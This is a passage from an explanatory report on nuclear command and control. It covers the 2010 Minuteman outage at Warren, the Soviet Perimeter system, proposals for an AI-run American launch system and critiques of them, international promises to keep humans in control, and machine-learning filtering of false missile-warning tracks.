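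A President can recall a bomber, but not a cruise missile it has already released. The missile steers itself to the target using its own instruments, and may spend longer beyond human control than an intercontinental missile does.

### The fifty missiles at Warren

Launch equipment can also fail before anyone gives an order. On 23 October 2010, crews at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles, a ninth of the land-based force, for about 45 minutes.

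Each squadron's five launch centres regularly check the missiles' condition by sending them electronic queries. An Air Force spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that these queries got out of sync and jammed the line, as if 50 people were talking at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Closer to the Root Cause*, General Frank Klotz, then head of Global Strike Command, said the initial finding was that equipment had malfunctioned in one launch centre. Contact with the missiles returned after crews isolated that centre and shut it down.

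Investigators suspected a circuit board. The same type of part had failed at two other missile complexes, according to Voice of America's *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident* (2010). Troops who inspected the silos found no damage or sabotage. These findings were provisional because Klotz was still waiting for a review board to establish the root cause.

Officials said that an accidental launch had not been possible (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage*, 2010), and the Air Force said that it had never lost the ability to launch the missiles (Associated Press, 2010). The second claim is hard to reconcile with a report that the underground crews could no longer communicate with the missiles at all (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, *Out of Control*, 2010). The Air Force probably meant that an aircraft could have launched them by radio.

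The failure was on the "never" side, because missiles that received no signal did not launch. But one faulty part cut off five crews, who are supposed to back each other up, because they shared the same line.

### Launch control for the Sentinel

The Sentinel programme will replace the launch equipment as well as the missile. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center promised a new command and control architecture in its February 2026 statement, *Delivering deterrence*.

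The Air Force plans 24 launch centres and three wing command centres, one for each missile base, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sentinel ICBM Restructure to Bring 'More Capability Faster,' Top Commanders Say*. In 2010, the nine Minuteman squadrons had 45 launch centres. If the force stays at 400 missiles, each new launch centre would average about 17, compared with ten per crew in the existing design. The plans also include a $2 billion network of hardened underground links, which Army Recognition described in 2026.

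Fewer centres could mean that fewer crews can vote on, or block, the launch of a given missile. Alternatively, the new network could connect each missile to more centres than before. The published plans do not specify which will happen, or whether a launch will still need votes from two crews.

Software may determine much of what the machines do after the crew acts. GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) calls the Sentinel "software-intensive" and reported in February that the Air Force and its contractor had not finalized the software design. The auditors expected the first flight in March 2028, about four years late. After engineers assembled an inert missile in September 2026, *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (Stassis, 2026) put the first flight in 2027.

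The Air Force expects the first Sentinels to be ready for use in 2033 at Warren, where it is already building a wing command centre. The Minuteman III may have to remain in service until 2050, so crews could operate two generations of launch equipment at the same time for up to 17 years.

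## Has any country built a system that could launch without its leaders?

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, often known as Dead Hand, that could order a massive nuclear strike after an attack had killed the country's leaders. According to most accounts, somebody senior had to switch it on beforehand, and a small crew in a bunker had to act before any missile could launch. There is no public proof that any country has deployed a system that would launch without a human decision.

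Almost everything outsiders know about Perimeter comes from former insiders and the people who interviewed them. The Russian government has never published a technical description.

### Why Moscow wanted it

Soviet planners feared that a first strike would kill the country's leaders or cut their communications before they could order retaliation. Viktor Surikov, who spent more than 30 years building and testing missiles and related systems, said in 1993 that well-informed leaders did not trust their forces to absorb an attack and respond effectively. His interview appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a Pentagon contractor's study of how former Soviet officials had seen the Cold War.

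The main alternative was to launch before the American warheads landed. *Summary of Interview*, by Hines and Mishulovich, records the timetable given by Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had been responsible for the control systems of the land-based missile force. Radar would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first impact, and a launch order would reach every site in 13 seconds. That left the leaders a little over ten minutes to decide, based on a warning that might be false.

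Perimeter gave Soviet leaders another choice when they received a warning of attack. They could switch the system on and wait. If the warning was false, nothing would happen, and if it was real, retaliation would follow even if they died. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, a Wired article (Thompson, 2009), quotes a Russian named Zheleznyakov, who said the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists" on the Soviet side. The Soviet government's secrecy about Perimeter fits this purpose, because a secret system could still reassure the leaders who knew about it, even though it couldn't deter an enemy.

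### How it worked

Thompson's main source was Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who had worked on the system. In his account, Perimeter went through these steps:

1. A high official switched it on during a crisis. Until then it lay mostly dormant.
2. It monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
3. If it detected one, it checked its links to the General Staff's war room. If these still worked, and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passed with no further sign of attack, it assumed that somebody who could order retaliation was alive, and shut down.
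4. If the links were dead, it passed the authority to launch to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

On 13 November 1984, the Soviet Union tested a system that sent launch orders by rocket. American intelligence tracked two missiles launched 40 minutes apart, but the test looked unremarkable. Blair (1993) explained what had happened in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, after interviewing Russians who had designed and operated the system and checking key details with American officials. The General Staff sent a message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the unlock codes, which allowed the station to operate by itself. The station sent a launch order to a rocket carrying a radio transmitter. The rocket flew within range of an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan and relayed the order, and the SS-18 launched towards Kamchatka.

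In a war, several such command rockets would have flown over all the Soviet missile fields, transmitting for about half an hour. Their signal would have launched the missiles below without any action by local crews. Because Perimeter bypassed the launch crews as well as the leaders, no second crew could have blocked a launch by withholding its vote.

| Step | Who or what performed it | Do the accounts agree? |
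|---|---|---|
| Switching the system on | Senior leaders or the General Staff | Yes |
| Detecting explosions | Sensors | Yes |
| Checking contact with command | Machines, perhaps with officers confirming it | Mostly |
| Deciding to launch | A duty crew, or nobody | No |
| Launching the command rockets | Machines, after receiving the order | Mostly |
| Launching the nuclear missiles | Machines, on a radio signal | Yes |

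### Did the crew decide anything?

The accounts contradict each other on the most important step, whether the officers in the bunker had a real choice. Yarynich said they did, and David Hoffman, a journalist who also interviewed him, tells much the same story in his history *The Dead Hand* (2009). But Blair wrote in 1993 that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was totally automated. Korobushin had made a stronger claim in December 1992, saying that a system then in place would launch all the remaining missiles automatically, with "no need for anyone to push a button".

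Surikov told the same interviewer nine months later that this automatic version did not exist. He and his subordinates had designed a trigger that would launch the command rockets on the evidence of seismic, light and radiation sensors. The head of his institute and the Communist Party official in charge of military industry both approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, apparently by then chief of the General Staff, rejected it, and the trigger "was never realized". According to Surikov, Akhromeev acted on the advice of Korobushin, a general he trusted.

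Either one of the men was wrong or they were talking about different things. Both records are summaries based on notes rather than transcripts, so either man may have been misunderstood. Korobushin may have been describing Perimeter and left out the crew, perhaps because he thought of them as part of the machinery. Surikov's denial covers only the automatic trigger, since the command rockets certainly existed. He also had little reason to claim falsely that his superiors had rejected his own design.

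The Soviet military probably considered a fully automatic system, rejected it as too dangerous, and deployed one with people in the bunker. Pavel Podvig, an independent analyst of Russian nuclear forces, has reached a similar conclusion. Still, Hoffman and Thompson both relied heavily on Yarynich, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

Accounts differ on the crew's size and location. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* places three officers under the Ural Mountains in 1985. A 2009 Daily Kos post describes three or four in a buried concrete globe outside Moscow, and Blair places the radio bunker about 40 miles south of the city. Beudot may have confused this bunker with the command posts that Blair says were still under construction in the Urals in 1993.

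If the crew had to act, it was strictly in the loop, but it had very little information. The Daily Kos post describes a checklist of three conditions: the system was on, communication with the leadership was lost, and there was evidence of nuclear strikes. During a crisis, one missile fired at Moscow by accident could have satisfied all three. The officers could not have asked anyone whether the attack was deliberate, or whether a surviving leader was trying to end the war. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would have done alone in the bunker, he answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

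The best safeguard was probably that the system was normally off. Asked by an interviewer whether an earthquake could trigger it, Korobushin replied that it was to be activated only in a crisis. That reduces the risk in ordinary times, but in a crisis leaders are more likely to switch it on, and conventional attacks or sabotage are more likely to cut their communications.

### Is it still running?

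General Sergei Karakaev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told Komsomolskaya Pravda in December 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. Viktor Yesin, a retired general, said in a 2018 interview that it was working and had even improved. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) cites this interview but calls Yesin a former commander of the Rocket Forces, when he had been their chief of staff.

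Former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the "Dead Hand" in July 2025 during an online quarrel with President Trump, but he was making a threat and gave no information about the equipment. We can't tell from any of these statements whether a crew still has to act, or whether Russia has added newer software. Karakaev's statement is the best evidence that the system survives, because he commanded the force at the time, but he also had an interest in making adversaries believe it.

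### A rocket and a letter

The United States also built command rockets. Under the Emergency Rocket Communications System, the Air Force replaced the warheads on a few Minuteman missiles in Missouri with radio transmitters. A crew could record an emergency action message on the transmitter and launch the missile, which would broadcast the message during its flight to bombers, submarines and other missile crews. The Air Force retired these rockets in 1991.

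Unlike Perimeter's rockets, American command rockets repeated an order that a person with authority had already given, and the crews who heard it still had to authenticate it and turn their keys. The United States also had sensors around the world for detecting nuclear explosions, but Thompson writes that fear of accidents kept it from combining them with the rockets into an automatic system. Instead, it delegated authority to military commanders in case the President died, which Blair called America's "own version of the doomsday machine".

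In Britain, a new Prime Minister writes a letter by hand to the captain of each of the country's four ballistic-missile submarines. The letter stays in a safe on board, and the captain opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government. Its instructions are secret, but according to former officials, the options include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the captain, and placing the submarine under an ally's command. When a Prime Minister leaves office, the letters are destroyed unread.

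Like Perimeter, the letters let leaders decide in advance what should happen after they die. But a captain at sea is hard to find and can listen for signs of a surviving government for days, whereas silos and bunkers are fixed targets. The letter may also tell the captain not to fire, while Perimeter could only pass on an order to launch.

Both arrangements carry risks. A captain could mistake a long communications failure for the end of the state, and a letter written years earlier could not take account of who had attacked or why. But nothing would happen unless the captain acted, and the American rocket also depended on a person to act.

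North Korea passed a law in September 2022 that requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its nuclear command system. The law doesn't mention a machine, and "automatically" may only mean that commanders already have orders to launch.

### The case for an American Dead Hand

American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin argued in 2019 that new Russian and Chinese weapons could leave a President too little time to respond. They pointed to stealthy cruise missiles, which are hard to track, and hypersonic cruise missiles, which might hit their target six minutes after launch. If an enemy thought it could destroy the command system before the President gave an order, deterrence might fail.

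They considered four remedies: making American forces better able to survive a first strike, striking first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to attack, placing weapons near adversaries to put them under the same time pressure, and building a command system based on AI. In the AI system, the President would approve responses in advance, and the software would detect an attack, choose among those responses and direct the forces. They wrote that the United States "may need" such a system, but admitted that AI's failures were "numerous" and that no system could learn from repeated nuclear wars.

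This would be far more automatic than Perimeter, as they acknowledged. Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, while their system would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons. NORAD's commander makes that assessment today, and the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 tested it. With the illustrative figures used earlier for a single warning sensor, a machine that launched on one alarm on an ordinary day would be wrong about 99 times in 100. Requiring more evidence would make the system safer but use up the time it was supposed to save.

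O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet*, replied that the danger was not new. Over long distances, a hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than a ballistic missile, so it gives leaders more time, although they would know less about where it would land. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo cannot reach STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real threat, but they have been one for decades.

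His second objection was to the machine itself. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned software that mastered Go, but a Go player can always see where the pieces are. In a war, an enemy would feed false data to American sensors and destroy some of them. The software might launch by mistake if it treated the loss of data as a sign of attack, or fail to respond to a real attack if it ignored the loss. O'Brien accepted that AI could help analysts sort intelligence, but wanted leaders to protect their ability to command by cheaper means, such as mobile command posts, aerial refuelling for Air Force One, or letters of last resort.

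O'Brien's argument is stronger. His point that cruise missiles are an old danger is his weakest, because an old danger can still be serious. But even if a surprise attack killed the President, officials would then need to find a lawful successor and get an order to the submarines at sea, and neither task requires a computer to decide within six minutes.

### Would an automated threat be more convincing?

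A different argument for automating the launch decision is that it might make nuclear threats more believable before a war. A threat to attack a country that can strike back is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel has an advantage, because only the other driver can still avoid a crash. Handing the launch decision to a computer might work in the same way, since it would launch regardless of the consequences unless somebody had programmed it to take them into account.

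*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), later revised as *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), tested this idea with three survey experiments. The first surveyed 800 British citizens in September 2023, the second about 1,060 in February 2024, and the third 117 Members of Parliament in October 2024.

In all three, participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. Putin kept control of the decision in one version, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO's attack. Western intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. Members of the public read only one version, while the MPs read both in random order.

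| Effect of automating the threat | First public survey | Second public survey | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon | 12 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (about 39% for both) |
| Willingness to back down | Greater | No clear difference | Greater |
| Perceived risk of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

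In the first survey, 20% of those who read the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9% of those who read the other version. The automated threat was worded unusually bluntly, with a computer "rather than Putin" making the final decision. The second and third surveys omitted that detail because a real system might include an override. Among MPs, support for defying the threat was about nine percentage points lower when the threat was automated, a difference of ten or eleven people.

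The MPs became more willing to back down without thinking a nuclear strike was more likely, although the theory was that automation would make people back down by raising that expectation. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, or may have thought that an unprecedented machine would make retreat easier to explain to voters. Even in the first public survey, the perceived chance of a strike accounted for only a little over a quarter of the effect on willingness to back down. The finding for MPs could also be partly luck. With three outcomes tested at the usual 5% level, there is about a 14% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent.

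Most of the threat's power came from stating it openly. Before reading either version, participants in the 2025 analysis read a vaguer warning that did not mention nuclear weapons being used. Replacing it with an explicit threat under Putin's control moved MPs 0.39 points towards backing down on a seven-point scale. Replacing it with an automated threat moved them 0.56 points, so a leader could get about 70% of the effect without a computer. (Everyone read the vague warning first, which may have influenced the comparison.)

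In a survey by Schwartz and Horowitz, automated threats were more credible to the public but not to MPs, whose views matter more in a crisis. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), their August summary for a wider audience, says that automated threats "were more credible" in a survey of both groups. Their journal article is more careful and concludes from the MPs' answers that the incentive to automate is "somewhat limited". They do not recommend that any country build such a system.

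A leader would also have to weigh the gain against the risk of an accident. Suppose automation made the other side nine percentage points more likely to back down, but added a 1% chance of an accidental launch. Automation would be worthwhile only if the leader thought the resulting nuclear war would be less than nine times as bad as failing in Estonia. Hardly any leader could believe that, so the sensible course would be to announce the system and secretly leave it off.

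The other side could work this out too, and might call the bluff. Participants in the experiments were told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on, which removed that doubt. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that uncertainty could weaken the threat and suggest that a test could make a country's claim more believable. But the Soviet test of 1984 looked routine to the Americans who tracked it, and more than 40 years later outsiders still disagree about whether Perimeter needed a human decision.

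## Which laws and promises keep people in control?

No treaty forbids a country from letting a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed countries, all except Israel and North Korea, have made some statement in favour of human control, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The statements differ in which parts of the command chain they cover, and nobody outside a government can check whether it is keeping its word.

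### What the American texts cover

The Biden administration made the broadest American promise in its 2022 posture review, which says a human will stay "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a President's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers the warning, NORAD's assessment and the briefing on options, while "executing" covers sending the order and launching.

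General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, repeated the promise to the Senate in March 2025. In the same passage, which Hays quotes, he said the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He evidently thought a machine could help inform the President as long as a person also took part.

Congress set a narrower rule in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, which makes it US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards. The section names three concerns: how the weapons function, the validation of messages from commanders, and the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution" of a President's decision.

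The word "positive" makes this principle stricter than the 2022 promise in one respect. Somebody has to take an action, such as turning a key, before the weapons launch, and not using a veto wouldn't count. But the requirement starts only after the President has decided, so software could detect an attack, classify it as real and recommend a response without breaching the principle, provided that people then carried out the order.

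Section 1638 also applies only to AI. The automatic trigger that Surikov's team designed for the Soviet Union probably relied on fixed rules, which many people would not call AI, so a similar American system might fall outside the law. The 2022 promise doesn't have this gap because it applies to any kind of machine.

An act of Congress outlasts the administration that signed it, whereas a new administration can drop a posture review. However, Section 1638 is a statement of policy that uses "should" rather than "shall", and courts can rarely enforce such statements. A 2023 bill by Senator Markey, Representative Lieu and others would have gone further by denying federal money for any launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but it expired at the end of that Congress. The rules with the most practical force are probably the Air Force's own missile safety rules, which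 require both officers to authenticate a launch order, though the Air Force can rewrite them itself.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, number 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't require a human in the loop, and it allows weapons that select their own targets if they pass a review by senior officials.

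The Arms Control Association cites a definition the department adopted in 2012, under which a human is in the loop if a weapon needs an operator to select specific targets and authorize attacks on them. This definition suits a drone better than a nuclear command system. Planners select a missile's targets long before any crew receives an order, and a warning computer doesn't attack anything, so the definition doesn't help determine whether a human is in the loop for a warning.

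### Does automated warning already break the promise?

Read literally, the 2022 promise was untrue when the United States made it. Computers detect a launch, match the tracks and calculate the impact point without waiting for a person, and all three steps are critical to informing the President. Steering the missile and arming the warhead are critical to executing the decision, and nobody takes part in either after launch.

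The government probably never meant its promise literally. In the review, it promised to "maintain" a human in the loop, which implies that existing practice already complied, even though that practice included automatic detection. On this looser reading, a person has to act at some point between the sensors and the President. The crews who release warning reports and the NORAD commander who assesses them would meet that requirement.

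The looser reading permits a great deal. In November 1979 NORAD's computers sent a false attack warning to other command centres by themselves. The looser reading might permit even that, because officers still stood between the displays at those centres and the President. The promise also sets no limit on how much of a warning a machine may write. It would forbid a system that reported an attack to the President with no officer involved, but nobody has publicly proposed one.

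### What the Trump administration has kept

The Trump administration repeated the promise in a shorter form in May 2026, in its national report to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It said the United States will retain a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions", omitting the words "all actions critical to" from the 2022 version. The Arms Control Association treats this as reaffirming the old policy, and the drafters may have just wanted a shorter sentence. But a government could satisfy the new wording with a single person somewhere in the process, whereas the 2022 version requires a human in the loop for every critical action.

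This line matters more because no new posture review is planned. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that he didn't plan a formal one and that the declaratory policy of Trump's first term "was very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). That policy dates from 2018, four years before the human-in-the-loop sentence. The administration has neither formally replaced the 2022 review nor adopted it. In its statement to the treaty conference, the United States (2026) cited the national report and its 2026 defence and security strategies as evidence of its openness about nuclear policy.

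Congress doesn't appear to be adding new rules on human control. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), updated in November, lists provisions attached to the defence bills for fiscal 2027. These call for the Pentagon to provide a report on arms control and a briefing on ways to reduce nuclear and space risks. None of them concerns human control, though the survey covers risk reduction in general and could have missed a relevant clause elsewhere in the bills.

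### Promises abroad

In an August 2022 working paper for that year's NPT review conference, Britain, France and the United States jointly promised "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to informing and executing "sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. This matches the American wording except that "control and involvement" replaces "in the loop". "Involvement" is weaker than "control", since a person who merely watches a screen is arguably involved. (*Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), by Arms Control Association head Daryl Kimball, places the commitment at a UN committee in a footnote, but the association's own fact sheet has the right venue.)

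Britain had already promised in June 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times. That promise protects ministers' authority but hardly covers what officers and machines do on their behalf.

Efforts to spread the 2022 wording have had mixed results. The State Department put it into the first draft of a 2023 declaration on military AI but, as Kimball notes, dropped it from the published version. The wording returned in a "Blueprint for Action" from a summit in Seoul in September 2024, which Pakistan endorsed along with the three original countries. The blueprint is not binding, and China did not sign it, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* adds that the organizers did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

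Two months later, China accepted a narrower promise. According to the White House, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that it was necessary to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (The Star, *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons*, 2024). This was a change for China, which had previously refused to commit itself. But the statement doesn't mention informing or executing that decision. A country could keep this promise while letting software judge the warning, choose the targets and send the order straight to the missiles, as long as a leader approved the launch. In November 2026 the Congressional Research Service found it unclear whether either country had taken any steps in line with the statement.

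China's arms control white paper of November 2025 calls for humans to take "ultimate responsibility" and for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control, without defining which systems are relevant.

Russia told the 2026 treaty conference that human involvement and judgment play a "decisive role" in its handling of nuclear weapons, under strict oversight by the country's highest leaders. Russian diplomats have also opposed including terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that international law doesn't define them. They are right about the missing definitions, but "decisive role" is no clearer. Even a fully automatic version of Perimeter might fit the Russian statement, since senior leaders would decide when to switch it on.

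In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command systems. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that keep such systems under human control and oversight, and to affirm that the systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks them to put this into practice, which most of the other texts do not. The resolution is a recommendation and is not legally binding.

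In May 2026, the NPT review conference that received the American and Russian reports became the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. The reports therefore remain separate national statements. The conference's president, Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, later called the failure "not surprising" (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, 2026, *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*).

The table gives the most natural reading of each text. "If critical" means the text covers a function only if it is critical to informing or executing the decision.

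| Text | Warning and assessment | Planning | Decision to use | Sending and executing the order | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US posture review, 2022 | If critical | If critical | Yes | If critical | Executive policy |
| British-French-US paper, 2022 | If critical | If critical | Yes | If critical | Political promise |
| Directive 3000.09 | No | No | No | Weapon systems only | Binding inside the Pentagon, which can change it |
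| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | No | No | Yes | No | Political promise |
| Section 1638 | No | No | Takes it for granted | Yes, for AI | Statute, but a policy statement |
| UN resolution 80/23 | Yes, for AI | Unclear | Yes, for AI | Yes, for AI | Recommendation |
| US treaty report, 2026 | Yes, but loosely | Unclear | Yes | Yes, but loosely | Executive policy |
| Russian treaty report, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Probably | Unclear | National statement |

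### What Trump and Xi agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI or nuclear weapons at several meetings in 2026. Before the first, in Beijing in May, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) argued that the two could still make progress by sharing their views on how AI might cause nuclear escalation. In Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

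On 19 November, Presidents Trump and Xi met President Putin in Shenzhen. They reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The dialogue has no date, venue or agenda (Croucher, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, 2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's peace declaration (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

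The clearest claim about human control came the next day, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). This wording is much broader than the 2024 statement because it applies to every military decision, but weaker because it requires humans to be "involved" rather than in "control". Bessent was speaking in an interview, so his exact words may not reflect what the leaders agreed. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a week later neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

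### Could anyone check?

None of these texts includes a way to verify compliance. Satellites can count missile silos, so Kimball thinks countries could verify a freeze on launchers from a distance, but satellites can't photograph the software in a command bunker. An inspector inside the bunker might see an officer at a console and still not know whether the system needed the officer's approval to proceed or only allowed a veto. To find out, the inspector would have to examine the code, which would expose the system's weaknesses to an adversary, and engineers could change the code the next day.

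The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that countries may have no way to verify human control of each other's weapons.

Verification also requires agreement on what to verify, and SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds limited clarity on what governments mean by "human control", "meaningful human control" or "human in the loop". Governments could agree on a definition without showing anybody their software. For example, they could agree that a human is in control of a launch only if the launch requires someone in the command system to act.

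### Is a broad promise worth having?

Supporters see human control as a place to start. An analysis for the John Quincy Adams Society (2025), a network that favours a restrained American foreign policy, calls it a "modest but significant" way into wider arms control talks. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks nuclear rivals may find it easier to cooperate on AI than on other nuclear issues. It rejects the objection that AI changes too quickly for agreements to last, because militaries take years to absorb new technology and an agreement reached now would still apply during that time.

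Critics reply that in promising to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, governments have ruled out something they never wanted to do. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, and that AI instead makes humans more likely to start a war, through arms racing, miscalculation and speed. War on the Rocks similarly warned in December 2024 that preventing AI from taking control of the weapons "does little" about the real risks of an unintended launch. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) says the main initiatives neglect software that advises commanders.

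The critics are right that most of the danger lies in people acting on false alarms. Every false alarm from 1960 to 1983 would have been compatible with the Biden-Xi statement, and so would a launch that a President ordered because of one. But the critics underestimate the temptation to automate. Soviet officials seriously considered an automatic trigger, and Lowther and McGiffin have since proposed an American equivalent. A public promise gives officials a reason to refuse such ideas and makes it more embarrassing for a leader to threaten an enemy with a machine that nobody can stop.

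More specific commitments would do more to keep people in control. Kimball suggests keeping AI warning systems physically disconnected from launch systems and not using AI to select targets, either in the war plan or during a crisis. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), he also suggests independent audits and regular reports by military officials.

The first proposal looks the easiest to adopt, at least for the United States, where warning computers already cannot launch missiles without human action. A ban on AI in targeting would be harder, because planners already depend on software to match weapons to targets, and governments would have to agree on which programs count as AI. Independent audits would face the same secrecy problem as foreign inspections, unless a country let its own legislature or auditors carry them out.

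## Where would AI software be added?

Machine learning has come closest to American nuclear command in the processing of sensor data, where the Space Force paid for software that identifies false missile tracks. For most other functions, the public evidence consists of proposals, research for conventional forces, or analysts' inferences about secret work.

| Function | What the software would take in | What it would produce | Who would use it | Public status |
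|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor discrimination | Tracks from infrared satellites | A judgment that each track is real or false | Satellite warning crews | Developed with Space Force money; entry into service unconfirmed |
| Data fusion | Radar, satellite, video and intelligence data | A combined picture and alerts with confidence scores | Operators and other machines | Prototypes sought in September 2026, with no stated nuclear role |
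| Intelligence summaries | Intelligence reports and news | A short account of what an adversary is doing | NORAD's staff and commander | Inferred |
| Planning and target updates | New intelligence and the state of the forces | Revised target priorities and strike options | STRATCOM's planners | Inferred for nuclear plans; in use for conventional targeting |
| Communications routing | The condition of each link | A choice of route | Network equipment and its operators | Proposed |
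| Cyber defence | Network traffic and activity logs | Alarms, or the isolation of a suspect computer | Network defenders | Research; no documented nuclear use |
| Maintenance | Equipment readings and fault records | Predicted failures and repair schedules | Technicians | Proposed |

Only the first two rows rest on published descriptions of particular projects. The others give the likeliest inputs, outputs and users.

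### Filtering false missile tracks

In 2022 Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force, held a competition for staff ideas. Anita McCorvey, whose office maintains the missile-warning satellite systems, won with a plan to use machine learning against false tracks. The prize was $3 million, and the project's total budget was $5.4 million (Sodders, 2023, *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*). Northrop Grumman developed the software.

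The software compares dozens of features of each track, such as its motion, speed and altitude, with patterns learned from operational records. In a trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, it could remove 80% of the false ones without discarding a real event.

How reassuring this is depends on how many of the tracks were real, which Sodders does not report. She reports about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. If the trial had the same ratio, only about 83 of its tracks were real, and a system that missed none of them could still have a true miss rate of up to 3.6%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of real tracks. If half the tracks were real, the limit would be about 0.006%.

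She also writes that Space Force staff track more than 6,500 "potential missile events" a month, but this figure and her first probably count different things. If the 6,500 include the false alarms, only about five a month are real, far fewer than the six to 20 missiles that Hayes gives for one quiet shift. If all 6,500 are real, there are almost eight million false alarms a month, or three a second, which no crew could review.

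It is also unclear what happens to a track the software rejects. Sodders describes reducing the number of false events operators see, but John Stengel, a Northrop Grumman director, told C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the software would still show the operator a doubtful track and let them decide. The crew can't correct the software's mistake if it hides the track. Labeling the track instead would let them correct the mistake, but they would have as many tracks to look at as before. Sorting the tracks to put the most likely missiles first would reduce the demand on the crew's attention without hiding anything, although in a large attack they might never reach the end of the list.

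The Space Force planned to accept the software by March 2025. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* reported that it would enter operational use at the SBIRS ground stations that year. There appears to be no public confirmation that it did. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems*, an undated product page, lists the software, but this doesn't show that it is in use.

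Meanwhile, the Space Force has been replacing the ground software for its warning satellites with FORGE. On 23 September 2025, a warning squadron in Colorado accepted a second delivery, which included new data processing, according to Space Operations Command. Space Systems Command credits the company SciTec with the processing software and promises faster detection, but its announcement doesn't mention machine learning or the false-track project. The Space Force may be using Northrop Grumman's software without publicizing it, or may have delayed or dropped that software while FORGE took over.

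### One picture from many sources

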